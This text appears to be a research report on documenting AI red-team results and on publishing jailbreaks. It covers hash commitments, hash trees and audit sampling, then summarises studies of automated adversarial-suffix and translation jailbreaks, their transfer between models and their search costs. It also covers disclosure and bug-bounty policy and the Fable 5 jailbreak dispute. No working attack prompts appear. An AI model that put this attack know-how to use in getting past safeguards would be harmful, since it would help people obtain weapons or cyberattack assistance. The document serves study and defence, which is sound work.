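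Suppose the bakery publishes version 1.0 of its dataset with 10,000 records. The judge labelled 600 answers as harmful, so the attack success rate is 6.00%. Forty of the records concern the wedding cake, and two of those are harmful. The maintainers then make three changes:

- In record 2417, a reviewer changes the label from "harmful" to "not harmful", because the answer names cardamom and the cake contains none.
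- The maintainers remove record 7302, an accidental copy of record 7301. Both have the label "not harmful".
- They withdraw record 5120, which reveals the real wedding-cake recipe and stands here for a record with dangerous instructions. Its label is "harmful".

Two archival standards help describe these changes. PREMIS, which the Library of Congress maintains, lists what a repository needs to know to preserve a digital file. The current version, *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015), has four main categories: objects, events, agents and rights. PREMIS treats objects as immutable, so any change produces a new object linked to the old one, according to the Society of American Archivists' *Preservation Metadata Implementation Strategies (PREMIS)*. Under this rule, the dataset's maintainers leave version 1.0 unedited, create version 1.1 and record which events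 led to it and who was responsible.

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the history of any item in terms of entities, activities and agents. For example, it can record that reviewer 02 corrected version 1.0 of a dataset to produce version 1.1. It can also record events before the dataset reached an archive, which in red teaming include the attack, the answer and the first label. PREMIS is weaker for these earlier events because, according to *Understanding PREMIS* (Caplan, 2009), its event types mostly describe what happens after someone submits a file.

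| Change | Sealed copy of version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Public change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label corrected in record 2417 | Old label | New label | Both labels, the reviewer, the date and the reason |
| Duplicate 7302 removed | Both records | Record 7301 only; nobody reuses the number 7302 | The removed record's number and label, and the record it copied |
| Record 5120 withdrawn | Full transcript and label | Number, topic and label, without the transcript | Notice of withdrawal |

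Before removing record 7302, the maintainers have to confirm that it is a copy. Two records with the same prompt and answer but different timestamps could be separate attempts, in which case both should count toward the success rate.

The withdrawn record should still count toward the success rate. If the maintainers dropped it, the rate for the wedding cake would fall from 2 in 40 (5.0%) to 1 in 39 (2.6%), although the chatbot had not changed. Withdrawals will usually lower the rate, because the most dangerous records come from successful attacks.

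Version 1.1 has 599 harmful answers out of 9,999, or 5.99%, with record 5120 still counted. A reader who has only version 1.1 and the change log can recompute the old result by restoring the old label and the duplicate, which gives 600 out of 10,000, or 6.00%. However, an auditor needs the sealed copy to relabel record 5120.

Both versions must also include the rules for excluding records, the program that calculated the rate, the judge's version and rubric, and the exact identifier of the chatbot. Caplan adds to this list the software needed to open the file, since formats become obsolete. If an archive converts the file to a newer format, it should keep the original as well, because the converted file will not match the original's checksum.

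### How to withdraw a record in public

An archive that withdraws a record should leave a notice such as "Record 5120, withdrawn on 14 May 2026 because the answer contains usable instructions. Label: harmful. Approved auditors may apply to read it. Next review: May 2027." Navaie proposes something similar for safety research in general, a list of withheld items with the justification, the route to access and the condition for reconsidering the decision.

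The Library of Congress vocabulary in Lyrasis' *Event Types* distinguishes deaccession, the formal removal of an item from a collection, from deletion. Record 5120 leaves the public collection, but the archive keeps it. Its number has to remain because the record contributed to a published result, unlike the identifiers of intermediate files, which CCSDS advises projects to discard along with the files.

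The recipe is also in the public copy of version 1.0. Removing it there creates a redacted edition, which needs its own identifier. The maintainers cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can use the notice to find the dangerous record. The notice should therefore describe the content only in general terms. Screening the records before publication is much safer.

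### Identifiers and certified repositories

A version number helps readers only if they can still use it to find the right file. A digital object identifier (DOI) stays the same when a file moves, because the repository updates the web address registered for it. Navaie wants researchers to assign DOIs to datasets and maintain versioned releases. Each version needs its own DOI. If all versions share one, a reader who follows it in 2030 may find a different file from the one a paper cited in 2026. If the repository withdraws a file, its DOI should lead to a withdrawal notice rather than an error message.

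A DOI lasts only as long as someone maintains it, and the owner of a GitHub project can delete the project at any time. Two kinds of certification help users find a more dependable repository for a dataset. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025), known as ISO 16363, provides the basis for auditing and certifying repositories, and ISO 16919 sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify them. CoreTrustSeal, an international scheme, asks repositories to describe their practices and supply evidence for reviewers. Its requirements for 2026 to 2028 are all mandatory (CoreTrustSeal, 2025). The previous set, listed in CoreTrustSeal's *Draft Change Log*, included requirements on provenance and authenticity, storage and integrity, and continuity of service.

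A certificate covers how a repository looks after its files. It is not evidence that a judge labelled the answers correctly or that the testers deposited all their records. The OAIS model allows an archive to be part of a larger organisation, so an AI developer could run one for its own red-team records. An auditor would then want someone outside the company to hold evidence of what the files contained.

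### Detecting changes with a fingerprint

That evidence can be a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the "h" changes the beginning to 185f8db3. Nobody can recover the file from the code except by guessing its contents.

An archive stores a file's hash, recalculates it later and compares the two. The *Preservation Events Controlled Vocabulary* calls this a fixity check and defines it as verifying that an object has not changed in a given period. The check detects damage as well as tampering, but repairing the file requires another copy.

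CCSDS recommends recording where the archive keeps its hashes and who can change them. If the hash is in the same folder as the dataset, an employee who alters a label can replace the hash too. The choice of hash function also matters. The web page for CoreTrustSeal's requirements gives a hash from an older function, MD5, which is adequate for noticing a damaged download. But researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, and nobody has published a way to do this with SHA-256. A dishonest developer could prepare two datasets with the same MD5 hash, publish the hash and decide later which dataset to show.

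### Sealing the records before the results are known

A hash commitment uses the same code to prove that a developer fixed its records by a certain date, without revealing them. The bakery would proceed as follows:

1. Before the first attack, it puts the prompts, the rubric and the rules of analysis in one file and publishes the file's hash.
2. It runs the test, saves the transcripts and labels in a second file, and publishes that file's hash before anyone calculates the success rate.
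3. It publishes the success rate.
4. An auditor receives both files, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

If the hashes match, the bakery did not rewrite the rubric after seeing the answers or change any labels after seeing the total. Maintainers can still correct mistakes in version 1.1, and the original stays available for comparison.

The bakery must publish the hashes somewhere it cannot edit or backdate them, for example with several outside organisations. In 1995 the company Surety began printing hashes of its customers' documents in small notices in *The New York Times*. To backdate a document, someone would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

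MLCommons could use this method for its sealed jailbreak benchmark. A reviewer who gained access in 2030 could then confirm that the answers were the ones graded in 2026. A government office could seal its plan for a covert test in the same way. In both cases, someone has to keep the files, because a hash is useless if, for example, a developer deletes the transcripts it was made from.

Two hashes match only if the files are identical byte for byte. If a spreadsheet program changes the format of a date in the file, the hash will change even if every result stays the same. The auditor should therefore receive the original file, not an export made for the audit.

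### Why guessable prompts need a secret random value

If a developer publishes a separate hash for each record, outsiders may be able to guess what some of the records contain. For example, if the records are prompts in a secret test, a rival could combine each of the 500 instructions in AdvBench with 1,000 known jailbreak templates and hash all 500,000 attack prompts. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second. Any match reveals a prompt in the secret test, and the rival could then train its model to refuse that prompt. Labels are even easier to guess because they have only two possible values.

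To prevent this, the developer adds a secret random value to each record before hashing it. A 32-byte value has about 10^77 possibilities, far too many to try. The rival may guess the prompt correctly but cannot confirm the guess without the random value. Later, the developer gives the auditor the record and its random value, and the auditor calculates the hash from both.

Each record needs its own random value. If all 10,000 records shared one, an auditor who received it to check a single record could use it to test guesses about the others against their hashes. The archive must also store the random values as carefully as the records, because nobody can check a record against its hash without them.

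### Checking one record out of 10,000

With a single hash for the whole dataset, an auditor needs every record to check any of them, and a mismatch does not reveal which record changed. A hash tree solves both problems. For four records with hashes A, B, C and D, the developer joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB, then does the same with C and D to get CD. Joining AB and CD and hashing the result gives the root, which is the only hash that has to be public.

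To check the third record, the auditor calculates C from the record and its random value. The developer supplies D and AB. The auditor combines C with D to get CD, then combines AB with CD and compares the result with the published root. If the two match, the record was in the sealed dataset in exactly this form. The auditor learns nothing from D and AB about the contents of the other three records.

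Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, rounded up. Ten thousand records therefore need 14 levels above them, since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. The auditor needs at most one supplied hash per level, so 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256, are enough to check one record.

An auditor can thus verify a few dangerous records in a secure workspace without receiving the rest. A hash tree also lets the maintainers withdraw the transcript of record 5120 and put the record's hash in its place, and readers can still calculate the root of version 1.0 from the redacted copy. Readers can still check the record's label only if the developer hashed the label and the transcript separately when it built the tree.

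### Auditing a sample

A program can check all 10,000 records against their sealed hashes in seconds, but this shows only whether the records changed after sealing. To find out whether they were accurate when sealed, an auditor has to compare them with originals held elsewhere, such as the provider's server logs or the testers' own copies. If that takes several minutes per record, the auditor may have time only for a sample.

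Suppose someone altered 1% of the records before the developer sealed them. The probability that a random sample of 300 contains at least one altered record is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This formula treats the draws as independent, but drawing 300 different records from 10,000 makes the probability slightly higher. If the auditor finds no alterations, the result supports the claim that fewer than 1% of the records are false, at 95% confidence, but does not prove that none are.

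Relabelling 100 harmful answers, or 1% of the records, would lower the bakery's success rate from 6% to 5%, and an auditor would probably detect the change by checking a random sample of 300 records. But hiding both successful attacks on the wedding cake takes only two changes, and a sample of that size would include at least one of those records only about 6% of the time. An auditor concerned about the wedding cake should read all 40 of its records.

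| Altered records out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the auditor notices every alteration in the sample and that the developer could not predict which records would be sampled. The auditor should therefore choose the records after the developer has published the root, because a developer that knew the choice beforehand could correct those 300 records and leave the others false.

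### Runs that nobody reported

A sealed dataset can be unaltered and still misleading, because a hash is no evidence that the developer included its unfavourable runs. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and its developer runs five campaigns of 100 independent prompts each. Each campaign has a 37% chance of finding no harmful answers, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five finds none. The developer could seal all five without altering them and show the auditor only a campaign that found none, and every hash would still match.

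An append-only log, which lets users add entries but not change or remove them, makes records harder to alter. Navaie calls for tamper-evident logs of the full research lifecycle, so that later changes are detectable. When a run starts, the testing software adds an entry with the run's number, the time, the exact model and the hash of the test plan. When the run ends, it adds the hash of the results. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing entry 17 would change the hash of every entry after it. If an outside organisation saves the latest hash every day, the developer cannot rewrite an older entry without being caught.

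A reader could see from the log that the developer had started five campaigns and, if given results from only one, could ask for the other four. Together, the five would probably contain about five harmful answers to 500 prompts, close to the true rate of 1%. An unfinished run would also leave an entry that the developer would have to explain. A clinical trial's audit trail, by comparison, covers changes to records within one trial.

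Websites already depend on logs of this kind. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a website's security certificate, the file that proves the site's identity, unless it comes with evidence that it is in public append-only logs. Certificate issuers log their certificates because customers have little use for unlogged ones. Regulators and large customers could give AI developers a similar reason to log their runs by disregarding any result from a run that was not logged before it started.

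The log is only a partial remedy, because a developer could first try the prompts on an unlogged copy of the model, remove those that succeeded, and then log a run with the rest. An auditor could look for such trial runs by comparing the log with the developer's server and computing records, but the developer controls those records too. Trial runs by outside testers are easier to rule out if the testers can reach the model only through a server that another organisation runs, since that server can log every request.

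## Whether to publish working jailbreaks

A developer can use a hash to prove that a recorded jailbreak has not changed, without revealing it. But an outsider has to run the jailbreak to find out whether it works, and anyone who can run it can also misuse it. Researchers faced this problem in July 2023, when Zou and colleagues released a program that produces jailbreaks automatically.

### The 2023 release

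The program searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request. It needs access to a model's internal parameters, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models and then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. At best, the strings worked for 86.6% of test requests with GPT-3.5, nearly 50% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Some of the small models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5.

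Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They then released their code and printed complete transcripts of harmful answers, but quoted only fragments of the attack strings in the paper to limit harm. At least one full string circulated anyway. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that it worked on ChatGPT, although OpenAI had known about the attack beforehand.

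Zou and colleagues argued that the method was easy to implement and resembled published ones, so any dedicated team would have found it. They judged the direct added harm to be "small for the time being" because people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks, but they did not measure it. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. On their project website, they also doubted that developers could ever fully patch the weakness, since a similar problem in image recognition had resisted ten years of research.

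### What replication corrected

Because the method was public, other researchers could check how well the strings transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, made new strings and tried them on 13 open-weight models. They reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. On three of the models with more thorough safety training, the strings did not raise the success rate on average. Strings made for one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on another. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, even though they refused many harmful requests made without the strings. Developers could use this finding to choose better safety training.

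*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) corrected a more serious exaggeration. An earlier paper had reported that just translating requests into a less common language jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. It quoted the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found them mostly vague or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

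Neither correction required the original attack prompts. Meade and colleagues generated their own strings, and a translation attack is easy to rebuild from a description. The need for replication is therefore a good reason to publish methods, but a weaker reason to publish every working prompt. For a hand-written jailbreak, however, the prompt may be the whole method, so publishing the method can mean publishing the prompt.

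### How much useful help jailbreaks give

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, to measure whether a jailbroken answer would help an attacker. Its judge gives a refusal 0 and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. The researchers tried 37 known jailbreaks on three models, and only two scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective attacks used one language model to rewrite the request for another.

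One reason for the low scores is that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes this trade-off as consistent across recent evaluations.

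Most of these jailbreaks would therefore have been of little use to an attacker on their own. But when Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 for each request, the average score on GPT-4o rose to 0.95. A public collection lets an attacker try them all, although someone who knows little about the subject may not recognise the best answer.

More recent results are less reassuring. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the non-profit FAR.AI that counted an answer as harmful only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The tests still found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Human checkers reviewed 600 answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3%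 of the harmless ones. The checkers were not weapons experts, and for technical requests they assessed whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to evaluate, not whether it was correct, so some of the instructions may not work.

### How long jailbreaks work and how far they spread

Evidence on how long jailbreaks last comes from scattered tests. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers block widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions using techniques from papers, code repositories and forums. A patch can therefore stop a published prompt within days while the technique stays usable for much longer.

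For example, about a year after the 2023 attack was released, Souly and colleagues found that two versions of it still worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so advance notice had not led to a lasting fix for that model. The same versions did not work well on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers suspect that developers had trained these newer models against such strings.

A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on others, but the most effective one often differs between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 91 jailbreak templates on 150 small models. They started with 75 models that the earlier DataDecide project had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 mixes of text, and made two versions of each by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The most effective template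 was the same in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety training examples, but in 27% of pairs that came from separate DataDecide training runs on the same text.

A larger set of jailbreaks transfers much better than the single best template. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their 3,212 attack prompts that worked best on one model. These prompts worked 93% as often on a model trained separately on the same text, and 92% as often on a model trained on different text. The models had only a billion parameters, similar safety training and no filters around them, so attacks may transfer less well between commercial products. Still, the results suggest that publishing a large collection endangers other models more than publishing one prompt does.

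Open-weight models are a particular concern because nobody can patch downloaded copies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says open models lag the leading closed ones by four to eight months. A jailbreak that does little harm with today's open models could become more dangerous if it also works on the next generation.

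Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it, or download a version that someone else has already retrained. Dolphin is one such model. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write many of its harmful test requests. When an equally capable model without safeguards is available, a new jailbreak mainly adds convenience.

Defenders also use public jailbreaks. The safety-training data in Chang and colleagues' main experiment included jailbreaks that people had collected online. Small developers and academic groups that receive no private reports depend on such collections. But some of the prompts also appear in benchmarks, so Chang and colleagues had to remove these from their test.

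### What a release saves an attacker

Attackers were sharing jailbreaks long before most researchers studied them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website, active from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted for those that worked. Publishing a jailbreak that anyone could find there adds little danger. This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks that are hard to find, and FAR.AI's tests give a rough idea of the difference.

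| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Releasing one of the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would save an attacker about $58 in search costs, while releasing one for Claude Fable 5 would save at least 240 times as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would first have to collect the techniques and write software to combine them, so publishing the toolkit could help attackers more than publishing any single jailbreak.

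Skill matters at least as much as money. Combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer worked on Grok 4.5 in 77% of cases, compared with 6.3% for random ones. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can break stronger safeguards. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Defences can also improve. Davies's figures show that the time UK AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An unskilled attacker may never find such a jailbreak, but could easily copy one that an expert had published.

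There is some evidence that dangerous people want jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The paper does not trace either case to a jailbreak that researchers published.

None of these studies measured how much harm a release adds. Souly and colleagues measured the quality of answers, Chang and colleagues measured transfer, and Timm and colleagues estimated search costs. A provider could estimate the added harm better by searching its logs for a technique before and after publication and counting how many additional users got dangerous help with it. It could compare the change with the trend for similar unpublished techniques. The count would miss attacks on downloaded models and wouldn't account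 for attackers who had switched from another jailbreak, but it would be better evidence than Zou and colleagues' estimate of "small".

Another argument for release is that secrecy protects weak products. FAR.AI partly avoided this problem by publishing how many jailbreaks worked on each model while withholding some of the attacks. Customers can see that Grok 4.5 performed worse than Claude Fable 5 without receiving a prompt that works on either, though they have to trust FAR.AI's scoring. FAR.AI sent unredacted transcripts privately to the affected providers.

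### Notice, deadline, patch and publication

Software security has a standard compromise for such cases, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then waits a limited time, usually a few months, before publishing the details so that the maker can prepare a patch. The deadline prevents the company from suppressing the finding indefinitely. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports that affect several companies.

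Zou and colleagues gave notice, but published without a fix for the underlying weakness. The comparison with software is difficult here because a software patch can remove a faulty line of code, while a patch for a jailbreak may block one version and miss the next. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never publish. But the provider of a hosted model can update it for every user at once, whereas software users often install patches late, so a fairly short deadline may give the provider enough time to block a particular prompt. For an open-weight model, a deadline gives the developer time to warn users and improve the next version, but it doesn't protect existing copies.

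Several groups have tried to adapt the software disclosure system for AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a version that covers more than security vulnerabilities. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that each report include how often the harmful output appears. Without this figure, a company could try a jailbreak that works only some of the time, see it fail once, and wrongly dismiss the report.

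A test version of one such system, FLARE-AI, came out in July 2026. It turns a form with six required fields into a standard report (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The aim is to send one report to every affected developer, since a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports this way. FLARE-AI resembles CERT/CC's platform for software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. Neither CERT/CC nor FLARE-AI can force a developer to respond.

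A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to judge a jailbreak that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

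According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, the government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner, while Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its decision.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests. A private report had therefore been enough for Anthropic to build a targeted fix in less than three weeks.

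Publishing the technique could have been dangerous unless Anthropic was right about the weaker models, in which case it would have given attackers almost nothing new and independent experts could have settled the argument quickly. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Such an assessment would have been useful before the shutdown, though outsiders would still have to trust the assessors.

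A common scale could make such assessments easier to compare. In a draft, Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain them. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would now rate as harmless because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. By this logic, some secret jailbreaks become safe to publish once other tools offer the same abilities.

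The draft is less convincing on secrecy. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, even though someone else could still discover the same technique. FAR.AI's results suggest that other people could independently find many of the jailbreaks for weaker models.

### Bug bounties that outsiders cannot check

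In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them.

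Confidentiality protects the public before a fix, but afterward it also protects the company from scrutiny. Suppose a developer announces that 100 people attacked its model and none found a universal jailbreak. A participant may believe that the company unfairly rejected a submission that met the standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies grade submissions by rubrics that participants cannot see. Confidentiality would prevent the participant from publishing the prompt, the answer or even a description of the dispute, so readers could not check the announcement.

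The agreements may also leave other companies exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms do not clearly allow a participant to report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They want agreements to permit such reports, notice to governments, and a general public account once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose a clearing house that would grade submissions by a shared rubric and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Both have a stake in these rules, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

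Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 already meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, it pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. The programme makes it harder to argue that developers can accept jailbreak reports only under permanent secrecy.

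Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher in this position can stay silent, which leaves the weakness in place, or publish the jailbreak, which helps attackers. Zhu and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

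### Prompts, code and answers carry different risks

Researchers can reduce the danger of publication by deciding separately about each part of a jailbreak record.

| Part | What an attacker gains | How long the danger lasts | What is hard to check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | Usually little, because most models refuse them | Long, if the request itself contains technical clues | Whether the requests were really harmful |
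| Attack prompts | A jailbreak that takes no skill to use | Until the provider blocks it, or indefinitely on downloaded models | Whether these prompts work as reported |
| Generating code | A supply of new attack prompts | Until developers fix the underlying weakness | Whether the method works on other models |
| Harmful answers | Instructions that need no jailbreak or model | Indefinitely, if they are correct | Whether the judge scored the answers correctly |

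Seed prompts can themselves be harmful. FAR.AI asked specialists to review 180 technically precise requests, and its report prints one about a drug-resistant bacterium with the names of the biological components removed. Had the names been left in, someone with the right training could have inferred an approach from the request itself. A short request for bomb-making instructions, like many in AdvBench, gives an attacker no such clue.

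Zou and colleagues withheld full attack prompts from their paper but released the code and the answers. The prompts were the part that companies could most easily block. The code remained useful for much longer, to attackers and to the researchers who corrected the claim of universal transfer. It was less useful to a beginner than a finished prompt because it demanded more from its users. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of computing for each attack string, and many of their strings failed. MLCommons withheld both the prompts and the code for its jailbreak benchmark.

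The harmful answers are the hardest part to justify publishing, because no later patch can make correct weapon instructions safe. Researchers can often avoid this problem by choosing different questions. Souly and colleagues selected requests that models refuse but that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would add no dangerous knowledge. Anyone can then check whether the jailbreak works and whether the judge scored it fairly. Such a test cannot show that the jailbreak would produce correct answers to harder questions about weapons. To check that, an expert still has to read the dangerous answers.

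## Who may see the records: tiers of disclosure and controlled access

A developer that cannot publish its most dangerous test records must decide who else may examine them. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 divide test records into tiers, from those anyone may read to those almost nobody outside the developer sees.

### What each proposal would release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The Forum is an industry body, and the brief reflects preliminary thinking among its member companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford wrote their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sort claims rather than records. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper and request a tier for the evidence behind it. Navaie includes a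 "disclosure ladder" in a code of conduct for safety research.

| | Industry brief | NeurIPS proposal | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, outline of the methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, limitations | Prompts, code, rubrics, datasets or stand-ins for them, version identifiers | Code, data, evaluation software and overall results, with attack details redacted where necessary |
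| Restricted | Detailed methods and analysis, for trusted agencies, researchers, developers and vendors | The full evidence, for a confidential panel or approved auditors | Sensitive material, for vetted people who repeat or attack the work |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, for those who need them to act | Evidence that not even a panel may see | Material held back until the risk falls, with a public notice that it exists |
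| Who chooses the tier | Not specified | Authors, subject to reviewers | A committee whose members sign a public log |
| Effect on the claim | None specified | The claim shrinks | None specified, but claims that support a release need the most checks |

Each scheme would let different people see a working jailbreak. The Forum would restrict it to the developer, the evaluator and security agencies until someone had fixed the weakness or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. Vishwarupe and colleagues would show it to a panel. Navaie would let vetted researchers try it, and would publish either a redacted version or a notice with a date for reconsidering the decision to withhold it.

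The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result, which could distort the public record. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and finds that two readily give dangerous help. If it names only the other eight, readers see only good results, and customers cannot avoid the two weak models. The brief is unclear about whether to name those two. It recommends naming a model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, but it also advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. It reports that some experts think claims of inability, such as "this model cannot help design a pathogen", call for more openness than other claims. A reassuring result gives attackers little to use, and outsiders need the details to check it.

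### A claim that shrinks with its evidence

The NeurIPS proposal's central rule is that authors must weaken a claim if no independent party can examine the evidence for it. The table applies this rule to an invented test with 500 requests for help with weapons.

| Who can examine the prompts and answers | What the authors may write |
|---|---|
| Anyone | "The model refused 470 of 500 weapons requests, and its safeguards are adequate for release." |
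| A confidential panel | "The model refused 470 of 500 weapons requests. A confidential panel found that this supports our claim of adequate safeguards for the version tested, with the caveats below." |
| Nobody outside the company | "Our staff recorded 470 refusals to 500 weapons requests. No outsider has examined them." |

The last version includes the number without the conclusion. A paper could still mention an unexamined test as background, but if its main result depended on that test, it would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical study of safety.

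The rule concerns who can check a claim, not whether it is right. A reader of the fully public version might object that 30 failures in 500 are too many for a release, and could use the 30 answers as evidence.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the middle tier with an invented paper that claims, based on 2,400 secret prompts, that a model stays below a threshold for helping with weapons. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported" but notes that the automatic judge's ratings differed from those of most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. It also notes that the testers gave the model no tools and did not check whether it recognised the test.

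That verdict seems generous. If the judge were wrong equally often on the full set, about 190 of the 2,400 labels would be wrong. Those errors could reverse the conclusion if the model was close to the threshold, though they may not matter if it was far below. The published summary does not include this margin. A panel's statement should, since the margin would reveal nothing about the prompts.

The rule would also miss many important claims, because developers make them in model reports rather than conference papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own publications lack. Regulators or large customers could apply the same rule to model reports, but the proposal does not include this.

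### Objections about burden, gaming and security

Most authors would spend only minutes on the new requirements, answering one question about whether their paper makes such a claim. Writing a full list of claims could take several hours. The panel would have five to seven members and begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. Each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of work, shared among the members. A single reviewer could handle secret material unrelated to weapons, cyberattacks, deception or large-scale risk.

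Reading 2,400 answers at one minute each takes 40 hours, which could use up the panel's allotted hours before anyone had examined the judge or the threshold. In practice, the panel would have to read a sample, and its statement should give the sample's size and selection method.

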